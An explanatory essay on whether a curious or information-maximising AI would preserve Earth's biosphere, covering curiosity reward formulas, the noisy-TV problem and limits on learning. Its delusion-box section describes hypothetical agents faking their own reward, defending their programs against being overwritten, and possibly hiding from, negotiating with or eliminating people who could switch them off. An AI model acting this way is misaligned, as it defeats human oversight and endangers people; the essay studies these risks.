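# Would a novelty-seeking or information-maximising AI prefer many diverse environments to a single biosphere?

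## The question and the ideas it rests on

A novelty-seeking AI aims only to encounter things it has not encountered before, and an information-maximising AI aims only to learn. Researchers have built small programs along these lines since the early 1990s, and some people hope that a far more capable one would protect life on Earth because life is interesting. Suppose such an AI is on Earth and can travel between planets and take them apart. Earth has a single biosphere, which consists of its living things, including humans, and the surroundings they depend on. The AI could also make other places to explore from the great deal of rock, ice, gas and sunlight within its reach. What would it do with the biosphere?

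### Staying, keeping and human welfare

Whether a novelty-seeking or information-maximising AI would "prefer" many environments to one biosphere is really three questions: whether it would stay on Earth or spread, whether it would keep the biosphere or use it up, and whether the humans in the biosphere would fare well. Answering one may not answer the others.

Whether an AI leaves Earth doesn't determine whether it preserves the biosphere. It could send probes to a thousand stars and leave Earth unchanged, or it could stay and turn the whole planet into computers and laboratory equipment. Keeping a record of a biosphere is also different from keeping the biosphere itself. A botanist who freezes the seeds of every plant in a meadow has kept something, but a builder can still pave the meadow. Even if the biosphere survives, the people in it may suffer, since an experimenter who wants to know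 how humans respond to famine has a reason to keep humans around but no reason to feed them.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, has worked on curious machines since 1990. His *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation* describes agents that earn reward while their predictions improve and grow bored when the improvement stops. In a 2017 Scientific American essay, *Falling Walls*, he predicted that some AIs would stay fascinated with life until they fully understood it, while most turned to space. The idea reached a wider public in July 2023, when Elon Musk presented his company xAI. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023) reported that Musk wanted to make the AI "maximally curious", on the theory that a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than its absence. The blogger Scott Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The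 xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies is usually bad for the flies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Musk in February 2026, asked why such an AI would not find robots more interesting than people.

### Agent, environment and reward

Most technical work on the subject uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The system that observes and acts is the *agent*. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the *environment* as everything other than the agent. A rainforest, a city, the asteroid belt and a rack of idle computers are therefore all part of the environment, and the formalism gives none of them special value.

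At each step, the agent observes its environment and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. The agent's *objective* is the rule by which it ranks courses of action, usually "collect as much reward in total as possible". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives very small examples, in which the agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of at most ten cells by ten. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching a goal cell. A five-step route to the goal therefore earns 45 points and a nine-step route 41, so the agent should learn to take the shorter one.

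The reward in that grid is extrinsic, a term that *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses for reward that comes from outside the agent and steers it towards a task. *Intrinsic reward* comes from the agent's own experience or learning. To reward novelty instead, a designer could drop the goal and give the agent 1 point for every cell it enters for the first time. The old goal cell would then give no more reward than any other cell.

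Rewards also arrive at different times, so an agent needs some way of trading a point now against a point later. The usual device is a *discount factor*, written $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for every step of delay. The agent then maximises

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that arrives after $t$ steps. The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the more far-sighted the agent, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) puts it. Small differences in $\gamma$ have large effects. One point a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 points today at $\gamma = 0.99$, and less than 0.00003 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

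Take an agent that can either burn a forest, which teaches it 5 points' worth at once and nothing afterwards, or study the forest, which brings 1 point per step for ever. Endless study is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ that comes to 10 points and the agent studies; at $\gamma = 0.7$ it comes to about 3.3 and the agent burns. The two choices balance at $\gamma = 0.8$. The rewards on offer are identical in each case, and only the agent's patience differs. (The sum assumes that study never runs dry, which for an agent that lives on learning is a large assumption.)

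### Uncertainty, measured in bits

To reward an agent for learning, a designer has to put a number on what it knows. The standard unit is the *bit*. An outcome to which the agent gave probability $p$ carries a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so that a certain outcome carries none, a one-in-two outcome carries 1 bit and a one-in-four outcome carries 2. *Entropy* is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

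$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip, the maximum for anything with two outcomes. If a coin is loaded to land heads nine times in ten, heads surprises the agent very little (0.15 bits) and tails much more (3.32 bits). Because tails is rare, the coin's entropy, the average surprise per flip, is only about 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

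An agent that does not know which coin it holds starts from a *prior*, the probabilities it gives its hypotheses before it observes anything. Suppose the agent blindly draws one of two coins from a drawer, one fair and one two-headed. Its prior is one half for each. It flips the coin once and sees heads. The two-headed coin was certain to land heads and the fair coin had an even chance, so the agent now gives the two-headed coin a probability of two thirds. Its uncertainty has fallen from 1 bit to about 0.92. If it had seen tails, its uncertainty would have fallen to zero.

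Priors matter more for an agent than for a spectator, because an agent chooses what it will see. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a set of idealised learning agents, cites a theorem to this effect. A Bayesian learner that only watches can overcome a bad prior if it gets enough data, but some priors are so bad that an agent that acts never corrects them, even though they give every hypothesis some probability. For example, an agent that starts out convinced that swamps are dull and dangerous might never enter one, and so never find out whether it was right.

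Knowledge-seeking agents are idealised agents whose only goal is to learn about their environment, which gives them a motive to explore it. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that they learn more effectively for that reason, and distinguishes agents that seek entropy from agents that seek *information gain*, meaning change in their own beliefs. Only the entropy-seeking agent has a reason to keep flipping a coin it already knows to be fair, because each flip still delivers 1 bit of entropy but teaches the agent nothing about the coin.

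### Irreversible change

A change is irreversible if the agent can never return to some earlier states after it. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (2023) gives a small example, a ring of positions with one consumable item, say a berry, at one of them. The agent can step left, step right, or eat the berry if it is at the berry's position. A step left undoes a step right, but nothing undoes eating the berry. Afterwards the agent can still move around the ring as freely as before, but it can never return to a state in which the ring has a berry.

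Leike and colleagues built a slightly more complex case to test whether learning agents avoid such changes. A box stands between the agent and its goal. On the short route, the agent pushes the box down to a place where it can't be retrieved. On a longer route, it pushes the box to the right and could later push it back. The visible reward covers only steps and the goal. A second score, hidden from the agent, deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. The team ran two well-known learning algorithms across its set of gridworlds. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden score in the worlds where the two scores differ. The team expected this because neither algorithm had a built-in mechanism for taking into account what the reward left out.

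Taken literally, the definition is very strict. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that even the careful push in this kind of box puzzle is irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back, so the exact starting state does not return. A measure based only on whether the starting state is still reachable gives both routes the maximum penalty. The paper instead measures how much harder each state has become to reach and averages over all states. This difference matters for a biosphere because the loss of one beetle species and the sterilisation of a continent are both irreversible, but no sensible measure should score them the same.

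### Final and instrumental goals

A person saving for a holiday wants the money to pay for the holiday, and perhaps wants the holiday for its own sake. The holiday is then a *final goal* and the money an *instrumental goal*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) applies this distinction to AI in *The Superintelligent Will*. An AI whose only final goal was to calculate the digits of pi would still seek computers to do the calculation and energy to run them.

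An agent can want information as a means to other goals or for its own sake. Almost any capable agent will want some information as a means, and the usual formal models value it that way, as the difference between how well the agent can expect to do with it and without it. In these models, information never has negative value, and a fact that will never change a decision has no value. An AI that only wants to calculate pi, for example, has no use for facts about the mating habits of beetles. Bostrom points out that these models assume knowledge has no value for its own sake. That assumption is false of the agents considered here, which would want the facts about beetles because they are new to them.

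For a purely curious agent, learning is the final goal and the biosphere is a means to it. A system whose final goals included the survival of life would differ from this agent, even if the two behaved alike for a long time. Curiosity as a final goal does not come automatically with intelligence, so someone would have to build it in. Bostrom lists scientific curiosity among the values that one cannot assume a superintelligence will have.

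### What "diverse environments" can mean

"Many diverse environments" can mean at least four kinds of thing. Other planets and moons already exist, and the agent need only get there. Built habitats and artificial ecosystems, perhaps with chemistries that never arose on Earth, take matter, energy and a good deal of engineering. Simulations take computers and power, and their variety is limited by hardware and by the agent's ability to invent worlds it cannot already predict. The fourth kind is variety within one world. A rainforest, a desert and a volcanic vent on the sea floor differ from one another far more than two stretches of lunar plain do, and an agent on Earth can visit all three. A single biosphere can therefore contain many environments, and how many depends largely on how finely the agent divides up what it sees.

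Bostrom notes that software can make exact copies of itself. An AI explorer therefore wouldn't have to choose between the Amazon and Antarctica, as a human would, because one copy could stay in the forest while others left. He also describes self-replicating probes, which are spaceships that build more spaceships from whatever they find on arrival. Building and launching one working probe would be enough to reach a large part of the observable universe.

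If an AI can copy itself, its designer must decide whose experience determines what counts as new. If the copies share their memories, a valley that one of them has seen is no longer new to any of them. If they do not, a thousand copies can each find the same valley new, and a novelty-seeking AI could collect a thousand rewards from it without going anywhere else.

An agent that can be in many places still cannot use the same thing twice. An atom in a tree is not available for a computer chip, and sunlight that falls on a solar panel does not reach the leaf beneath it. Any conflict is therefore over matter, energy and space, most of which lie beyond Earth. Stephen Omohundro, in Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), expects AI systems with many different goals to head for space for that reason, and Schmidhuber's 2017 essay puts the biosphere's share of the sun's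 light at less than a billionth. But Earth's matter is the nearest when the agent starts, and Bostrom thinks that projects such as simulated civilisations could easily use up more than one planet. He adds that even an AI that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, to compute better uses for the planet and build stronger defences around it.

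## What each objective rewards

To make an agent curious, a designer has to write curiosity down as a number that the agent collects at each step. The choice of formula matters even for ordinary objects. Under one formula a television showing static is the most rewarding thing in a room, and under another it is worth almost nothing. Most practical systems add the curiosity number to a task reward,

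$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}$$

where $r_t^{e}$ is the extrinsic reward, $r_t^{i}$ the intrinsic one, and $\beta$ sets how much curiosity counts. A purely curious agent has only the intrinsic term.

Four objects help to tell the formulas apart. A bare rock looks the same on every visit. A television between stations shows static, with each frame random and unrelated to the last. A forest changes with the light, the weather and the season, partly by chance but largely in ways that a patient observer could learn to predict. A box displays binary digits that it computes by a fixed rule from a secret starting number, the *seed*. Anyone with the rule and the seed could predict every digit, but to everyone else the display looks like static.

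### Counting visits

The simplest way to reward novelty is to count. If $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in state $s$, it receives

$$r(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

so the more often the agent has been somewhere, the less it earns by going back. With $\beta = 1$, the first visit earns 1 point, the fourth half a point and the hundredth a tenth. Nedergaard and Morales (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, explain the square root. Uncertainty about an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the bonus is an optimistic allowance for what the agent may not yet have found in that state. It never quite reaches zero, but it strongly favours spreading out. A hundred visits to one place earn about 18.6 points in total, while one visit each to a hundred places earns 100.

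The bonus for watching static depends on what counts as a state. A screen of 100 black-or-white pixels can show about $10^{30}$ different frames, so if every frame is a separate state, static practically never repeats and the agent keeps getting the full bonus indefinitely. If "standing in front of the television" is one state, the bonus fades as fast as it does for the rock.

What counts as new also depends on what the agent remembers. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes a family of methods that reward only what is new within the current episode, meaning one run of the task. Some count states, and others measure how far a new state lies from anything in the episode's memory. An agent whose memory was erased every night would find the same forest new every morning, but it would also find the same rock new.

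A designer can also reward the spread of visits as a whole. If $p(s)$ is the share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$, the objective is the entropy of those shares:

$$H = \sum_s p(s) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(s)}$$

The entropy of an agent's state visits is highest when the agent divides its time equally among all the states it can reach. Equal time in four states gives 2 bits. If the agent spends 97 per cent of its time in one state and 1 per cent in each of the others, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits. An agent that maximises this entropy would return to a rock with a single state as often as to any one state in a forest, and would spend more time in the forest only because the forest has more states.

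Nedergaard and Morales prove that the count bonus and the entropy of visits belong to one family of formulas, which differ only in the value of one adjustable number. They require that an intrinsic reward depend on the agent's information about its surroundings and not on how the agent encodes that information. Adding a condition on how the agent trades exploration against task reward leaves this family. Every reward in it depends only on how often the agent visits each state, so an agent can earn the reward without learning anything.

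### Prediction error and surprise

Another approach gives the agent a model that predicts what it will observe next, and rewards it when the prediction is wrong. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ the action, $f$ the prediction, and $\phi(x_{t+1})$ a condensed description of what actually came next. In words, the reward is the squared distance between what the agent expected and what it got. Surprise is the same idea in terms of probability:

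$$r_t = -\log_2 p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big)$$

When the agent's uncertainty is a bell curve of fixed width, surprise equals squared error up to constants, so the two usually rank objects the same way.

The rock soon stops giving reward because the agent learns to predict it. The forest gives a high reward at first, which then falls to a floor set by the forest's own randomness. Static keeps giving reward however long the agent watches, because the best guess for each pixel is mid-grey and that guess is wrong on every frame. Burda and colleagues note that even an agent with a perfect model would receive an average reward equal to the entropy of what happens next, so it would seek out whatever is most random.

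### Information gain and compression progress

Information gain rewards the agent for changing its beliefs. If $w(\nu)$ is the probability that the agent gave to hypothesis $\nu$ before an observation $e$, and $w(\nu \mid e)$ the probability it gives afterwards, the gain is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the old beliefs to the new:

$$\mathrm{IG}(e) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid e) \log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid e)}{w(\nu)}$$

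Information gain is zero when an observation leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, and it grows the more the observation changes them. Suppose an agent draws a coin from a drawer in which half the coins are fair and half have two heads. Flipping tails would give 1 bit, because it proves the coin is fair. Flipping heads would give about 0.08 bits, because it only makes a two-headed coin somewhat more likely.

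*AIXIjs* uses a slightly different measure, the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The two measures can give different rewards for a single observation. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that a swamp is lifeless, and then sees something that leaves it 50 per cent sure. Its uncertainty has risen by about half a bit, so its reward is negative under the *AIXIjs* measure. Under the Kullback-Leibler measure its reward is about 0.74 bits, because its beliefs changed a lot. The two measures are equal when averaged over everything the agent expects it might see, so an agent that plans by expected reward one step ahead would choose the same action under either.

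Compression progress, Schmidhuber's measure, puts learning in terms of storage. Let $L_t(h)$ be the number of bits the agent needs to store its history $h$, given what it knows at time $t$. Then

$$r_t = L_{t-1}(h) - L_t(h)$$

which is the number of bits the agent saves because it has just understood something. A year of tide readings might take 100,000 bits to store one by one. Once the agent discovers that tides follow the Moon and the Sun, the same readings might fit into 20,000 bits, and the agent collects 80,000 bits of reward, once. Static earns nothing because no amount of learning makes it shorter. A pattern that the agent already knows earns nothing either, because it is already as short as the agent can make it.

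Both terms in that formula use the same history, and so do both terms in the version that Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes, which is the fall in the model's total surprise at a stretch of past observations when the agent updates the model. Without this condition, an agent could collect reward by walking from a forest it predicts badly to a rock it predicts well, and learn nothing on the way. Schmidhuber's own designs moved in this direction. One system of 1991 earned reward for prediction error, another of the same year for improvement in prediction, and one of 1995 for the divergence between old and new beliefs. (Empowerment, which often appears beside these measures, is a measure of control and not of learning.)

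### The four objects compared

The box with the hidden seed is harder to classify because its value depends on the agent's reasoning ability. Suppose the seed is 128 bits long. An ideal reasoner that knew the rule and kept track of every possible seed could rule out about half the remaining seeds with each digit, gaining about 1 bit each time. After about 128 digits it would know the seed and learn nothing more from the box. A real machine cannot search through some $3 \times 10^{38}$ seeds, so it would find the box as unpredictable as the television. Burda and colleagues point out more generally that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partial view can make a deterministic world unpredictable, which affects the agent exactly as true randomness would. People dispute whether devices like this would draw a curious AI away from living things.

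| Objective | Bare rock | Static | Forest | Hidden-seed box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | Less with each visit | In full for ever if each frame is a state; otherwise like the rock | For a long time, as it has many states | Like static |
| Entropy of visits | A small share of the agent's time, without end | Most of the agent's time, if each frame is a state | A share that grows with its number of states, without end | Like static |
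| Prediction error, surprise | Until the agent can predict it | For ever | Much at first, then only for the forest's own randomness | For ever, unless the agent finds the seed |
| Information gain | Briefly | Briefly, until the agent knows that it is noise | As long as the agent's beliefs about it still change | At most the length of the seed, if the agent knows the rule; almost nothing if it can't find the seed |
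| Compression progress | Briefly | Almost nothing | As long as the agent finds new regularities | Nothing until the agent finds rule and seed, then one large payment |

Only information gain and compression progress rank the forest above static regardless of how the agent divides the world into states. They are also the only objectives under which an agent can exhaust the reward from an object. The count bonus comes closest to directly rewarding many diverse environments, but an agent can earn it very easily by watching a screen.

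### The noisy television

Researchers call an agent's attraction to static the *noisy-TV problem*. Hou and colleagues describe it as a confusion between *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks with more data, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data the agent collects. An agent rewarded for prediction errors, whatever their cause, will settle where the randomness is. That randomness may already be in the environment, like a television left on, or the agent may produce it, as it would by changing channels with a remote control.

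The best-known demonstration is an experiment by Burda and colleagues. They had trained curious agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, and had not seen the problem in the games, so they built a case to show it. They placed an agent in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, starting in the room furthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn left or right, or do nothing, and it received 1 point only for reaching the goal. An agent with only this reward never found the goal, while one also rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time.

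The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They tried two versions of the condensed description $\phi$, one from a random, fixed neural network and the other from a network that had learned to pick out what the agent's actions affect. Learning slowed drastically with both, though in long runs some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. These agents had a goal reward to draw them past the television. The purely curious agents considered here would lack that reward, so the problem would, if anything, be worse for them.

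One remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it from the prediction error. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested an agent that predicts both its next observation and how much error to expect from chance. The agent is rewarded only for error beyond that amount. In a small grid of rooms, one action replaced about half of the agent's view with random values. An agent rewarded for all prediction error then visited far fewer places than it did without the noise, while the agent that discounted noise explored almost as widely as before.

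Hou and colleagues reward improvement in prediction instead. Their agent has one network that predicts the next observation and a second that estimates the first network's error before its latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the present error. On static, the two figures match, so the reward is about zero. Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, the reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a fixed fraction of the information gain. Because this is only a lower limit, a large reward does not guarantee a large gain in information.

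Their clearest test used images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for improvement fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. The rewards of a noise-subtracting agent of the 2021 type took about 400 steps to reach zero. Until then they differed between the two cases, which would have drawn the agent to the random digits. A method that rewarded distance from remembered states kept giving the random digits a higher reward.

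The other tests show a drawback to seeking improvement. In a control task that involves rocking a car up a hill, an agent rewarded for prediction error covered 91 per cent of the possible states without noise and 13 per cent with it. The improvement-seeking agent covered 77 per cent without noise and 67 per cent with it. It did better than every other agent when there was noise, but several did better than it when there was none.

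*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) criticises methods of this kind for looking only at error. A model can reorganise itself for some time while its error stays level or even rises, and a measure based on falling error would then record no learning, or even a loss of learning. The paper instead looks at changes in the model's internal parameters, comparing the push from each new observation with the running average of recent pushes. It treats learning progress as an abstract target and every existing formula as a proxy for it.

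Novelty-seeking agents are still drawn to noise. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent given a widely used novelty bonus with one that tries to reach a given goal. The novelty-seeker spent roughly two to four times as long as the other agent in a room with a noisy television. The noise multiplied the number of possible states, of which the novelty-seeker visited 91 per cent and the other agent 36 per cent. The novelty-seeker's success at the task fell by about 11 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the other agent, so the distraction did limited damage to its performance in this small environment.

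So the prediction that a curious AI would spend all its time watching static holds for only some designs. Designers who want to avoid that behaviour now have several partial remedies.

### Seeking entropy or seeking information

The theory of knowledge-seeking agents went through the same correction. It builds on AIXI, a mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. AIXI depends on a reward that someone else defines. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed the knowledge-seeking agent, which needs no such teacher. It keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and prefers observations that it thought improbable. *AIXIjs* gives two versions of the reward for an observation $e$:

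$$u_{\text{Square}}(e) = -\xi(e) \qquad\qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}(e) = -\log_2 \xi(e)$$

where $\xi(e)$ is the probability that the agent gave to $e$, averaged over its hypotheses. On average the Shannon version earns the entropy of what it expects to see. The Square version behaves similarly, except that its reward has a ceiling of zero, while the Shannon reward can grow without limit as events become rarer.

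Orseau's proposal makes good sense in a deterministic world, where the same action in the same circumstances always has the same result. An agent that cannot predict what will happen there must be ignorant of something, and every surprise teaches it something. In a world with real chance this is no longer true. *AIXIjs* separates the two sources of unpredictability:

$$\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\, \nu(e)$$

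Here $w(\nu)$ is the probability the agent assigns to hypothesis $\nu$, and $\nu(e)$ is the chance of the observation if $\nu$ is true. Before the first flip of the coin from the drawer, the agent expects 0.81 bits of surprise. About 0.31 bits of that is expected learning about which coin it holds. The other 0.5 bits is noise, because there is an even chance that the coin is fair, and each flip of a fair coin carries 1 bit of randomness. An entropy-seeking agent is rewarded for all 0.81 bits, and an information-gain agent for only the 0.31 bits of learning.

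That is why the entropy-seeker keeps flipping a coin it knows to be fair, and it is even less likely to leave a richer source of noise. A device that emits one of 256 symbols at random gives the Shannon agent 8 bits at every step, indefinitely, and few things it could study elsewhere would reward it so steadily. *AIXIjs* compares the device to a detuned television and describes the agents as "hooked on noise". In its simulated grid, both entropy-seeking agents stayed with the noise and did not explore, while an information-gain agent explored normally.

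Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) defined that information-gain agent for worlds that contain chance in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. They show that it does not treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict correctly even the consequences of actions it does not take. Such an agent could in principle know what burning a forest would do without burning it. But the result applies to an ideal agent with unlimited computing power and a prior over every computable world. A real machine would have to learn much more of what it knows by trying actions.

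### The delusion box

An agent that can act on the world can also act on its own sensors. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use that ability to deceive themselves. The agents are idealisations of the AIXI type, and the paper offers "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, so it is best read as a careful thought experiment.

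Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment, where everything of substance happens, and a *delusion box*, which each observation passes through on its way to the agent. At every step, the agent acts on the inner environment and gives the box a program that can rewrite the observations. The box changes nothing at the start. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to suspect that the box is there.

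A *reinforcement-learning agent* tries to maximise a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. If $P$ is the probability it gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ is the average reward it would get without the box, it will use the box when $P > 1/(2 - \bar r)$, if not sooner. For example, an agent that could earn 0.5 per step without the box will use it by the time $P$ exceeds two-thirds.

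A *goal-seeking agent* is rewarded when its observations show that it has reached some goal, and the reward is greater the sooner this happens. If the goal is to see the view from a summit, the climb takes thousands of steps, but the box can display the view almost at once.

A *prediction-seeking agent* earns a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is complicated, so the agent makes mistakes when predicting it. It therefore blocks out the world and observes the output of a program that produces only zeros, which it can predict without error.

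The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can. Suppose it starts with 1,000 equally likely candidate worlds, of which 100, including the real one, contain a delusion box. Images the agent makes for itself can at most confirm that a box exists, which removes 900 candidates. To remove the other 99, it has to observe the inner environment, which it cannot do while the box covers its view. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently, which still allows occasional use. Their argument strictly covers only a version of the agent that already knows which world is real and acts to rule out the rest. They expect similar behaviour from the version that has to learn which world is real.

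"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" describes the knowledge-seeking agent as "interested in every part of its environment", especially the inner part, because it is more complex. The other three agents want only a certain kind of input, and the world matters to them as one way of getting it. The knowledge-seeking agent is the closest this theory comes to supporting the hope that a curious AI would value a biosphere, since a biosphere is a complex part of the inner environment and a fake one would not satisfy the agent. But the support is thin, because the agent wants to find things out and may cut down a forest to count the tree rings, even if it refuses to fake its view of the forest.

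The knowledge-seeker in this argument is also an entropy-seeker, but its world is deterministic. It avoids the box because it can predict the output of a program it wrote itself. In a world with a real source of randomness, it would have the same reason as Orseau's other entropy-seekers to sit and watch the noise, even without a box.

### What the threat of death changes

Nothing can harm these agents until Ring and Orseau place the agent's own program inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. An agent whose program has been replaced no longer pursues its goal, so in that sense it can die. For comparison, they add a *survival agent*, whose only goal is to keep its original program intact. In some worlds this agent stops exploring. If an action has led to its program being temporarily deleted often enough, the agent never tries that action again, so it never discovers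 whether the danger has passed.

The reinforcement-learning agent turns into a survival agent. With the box, it gets full reward at every step for as long as its program is intact, so its only remaining task is to protect that program. Ring and Orseau show this for a simple case in which the program can be replaced only by a "simpleton" program that always does the same thing. The reinforcement-learning agent can still watch for danger, because it needs to fake only the reward. The prediction-seeking agent has to replace everything it sees, so it must either stop observing the world, which is dangerous, or observe it and make prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent may first look for somewhere safe to use the box, and Ring and Orseau suggest that it might do so by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

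The knowledge-seeking agent has to stay alive too, because an agent that has lost its program can no longer choose what to learn. But staying alive brings it no reward in itself. It has no endless supply of reward to protect and must keep finding new things, so it keeps exploring, though Ring and Orseau expect it to be "somewhat more timorous" in doing so. They conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI.

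Burda and colleagues saw a small example of this in the Atari game Breakout. Their agent received no signal that a game was over, so losing its last life only sent it back to the opening screen. It had seen that screen many times and could predict it well, so it learned to stay alive to avoid it.

For a knowledge-seeker on Earth, the threats to its program would include people who could switch it off or rewrite it. Ring and Orseau do not discuss how it would deal with them. It could hide from them, negotiate with them or eliminate them. Its interest in studying people would weigh only against eliminating them, and only while it still had something to learn from them.

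## What happens when there is a finite amount to learn

The more there is to learn, the longer a knowledge-seeking agent would have a reason to keep people and forests available for study. If its reward is information gain, the total reward it can expect has an upper limit, which anyone who knows the agent's prior can calculate before it acts.

### The ceiling on learning

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) treats the whole environment, $\mathcal{E}$, as an unknown. The entropy of the agent's prior, $H(\mathcal{E})$, is the number of bits the agent should expect to need in order to identify its environment. Once it has taken in a history of observations $h$, it should expect to need a further $H(\mathcal{E} \mid h)$ bits. If the prior entropy is finite, the information the agent can expect to gain from the history is the difference:

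$$I(\mathcal{E}; h) = H(\mathcal{E}) - H(\mathcal{E} \mid h)$$

The remaining entropy cannot fall below zero, so the expected gain can never exceed $H(\mathcal{E})$.

Adding up the rewards step by step gives the same answer. Let $H_t$ be the entropy of the agent's beliefs after step $t$. Under the measure in *AIXIjs*, the reward for each step is the fall in entropy, so over $T$ steps the agent collects

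$$(H_0 - H_1) + (H_1 - H_2) + \dots + (H_{T-1} - H_T) = H_0 - H_T \le H_0$$

Everything between the first term and the last cancels. The Kullback-Leibler measure has the same average, so the same ceiling applies to the agent's expected gain. The gain in a single lifetime can exceed that ceiling. An agent that gives one of two hypotheses a probability of 1 per cent has a prior entropy of only 0.08 bits, so it can't expect to gain more than that, but it gains 6.6 bits if that hypothesis turns out to be true.

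Suppose an agent considers itself equally likely to be in any of 1,024 worlds. Its prior entropy is $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. A perfect yes-or-no experiment that splits the worlds evenly leaves 512, a second leaves 256, and a tenth leaves one. Worse experiments take longer but do not raise the total information gained. If the agent tests one world at a time, its first test yields about 0.01 bits on average, and it needs about 512 tests on average to find the right world, but it still expects to gain 10 bits in all.

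Identifying a world can take few bits even when the number of possible worlds is huge. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that a six-by-six grid with two kinds of tile can take about 70 billion forms, too many for a program like theirs to hold in memory. Identifying one of them takes 36 bits.

The ceiling also depends on the agent's beliefs. If the agent in the example gave one of its 1,024 worlds a probability of one half and divided the rest equally among the others, it would have about 6 bits to learn instead of 10, although the world would be no simpler.

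Aslanides and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving the same kinds of agent two different sets of hypotheses about a maze. The maze was a ten-by-ten grid of tiles containing a dispenser that gave a reward three times in four. With the narrow set, the agent knew the layout and was unsure only where the dispenser was, which left at most 100 hypotheses, or 6.6 bits. With the broad set, it was also unsure about the walls, the number of dispensers and how often they gave a reward. The information-gain agent explored much more of the maze with the broad set. In one run it had discovered over 90 per cent of the maze by step 440 and was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited.

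How much an agent could learn from a forest would likewise depend on its hypotheses. An agent with hypotheses only about how much carbon forests contain could have nothing left to learn about the Amazon after one careful survey, while an agent with hypotheses about every species would still have much more to learn.

### Priors and worlds without a limit

The ceiling disappears if the prior has infinite entropy, which is possible even though its probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an agent divides a probability of one half evenly among 4 worlds, a quarter among 16, an eighth among 256, a sixteenth among 65,536, and so on, squaring the number of worlds each time. Each of the infinitely many groups adds more than 1 bit, so the total entropy is infinite.

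Even this agent may run out of things to learn, although infinite entropy means that it cannot put an upper limit in advance on how much it will learn. If it is in one of the 256 worlds, and chance plays no part in any world, it needs only 11 bits to find out which one.

Researchers sometimes choose a finite entropy for convenience. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe an agent named Inq, which pursues a task reward and explores in order to learn. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, and gives each the prior probability

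$$w(\nu) \propto 2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces environment $\nu$. The small positive number $\varepsilon$ makes long programs slightly less likely than they would otherwise be. Cohen and colleagues include it to keep the entropy finite, which makes the analysis easier. They then prove that Inq's probability of exploring falls to zero, essentially because it has only a finite amount of information to gain. The proof says nothing about how much there is to learn in the actual universe.

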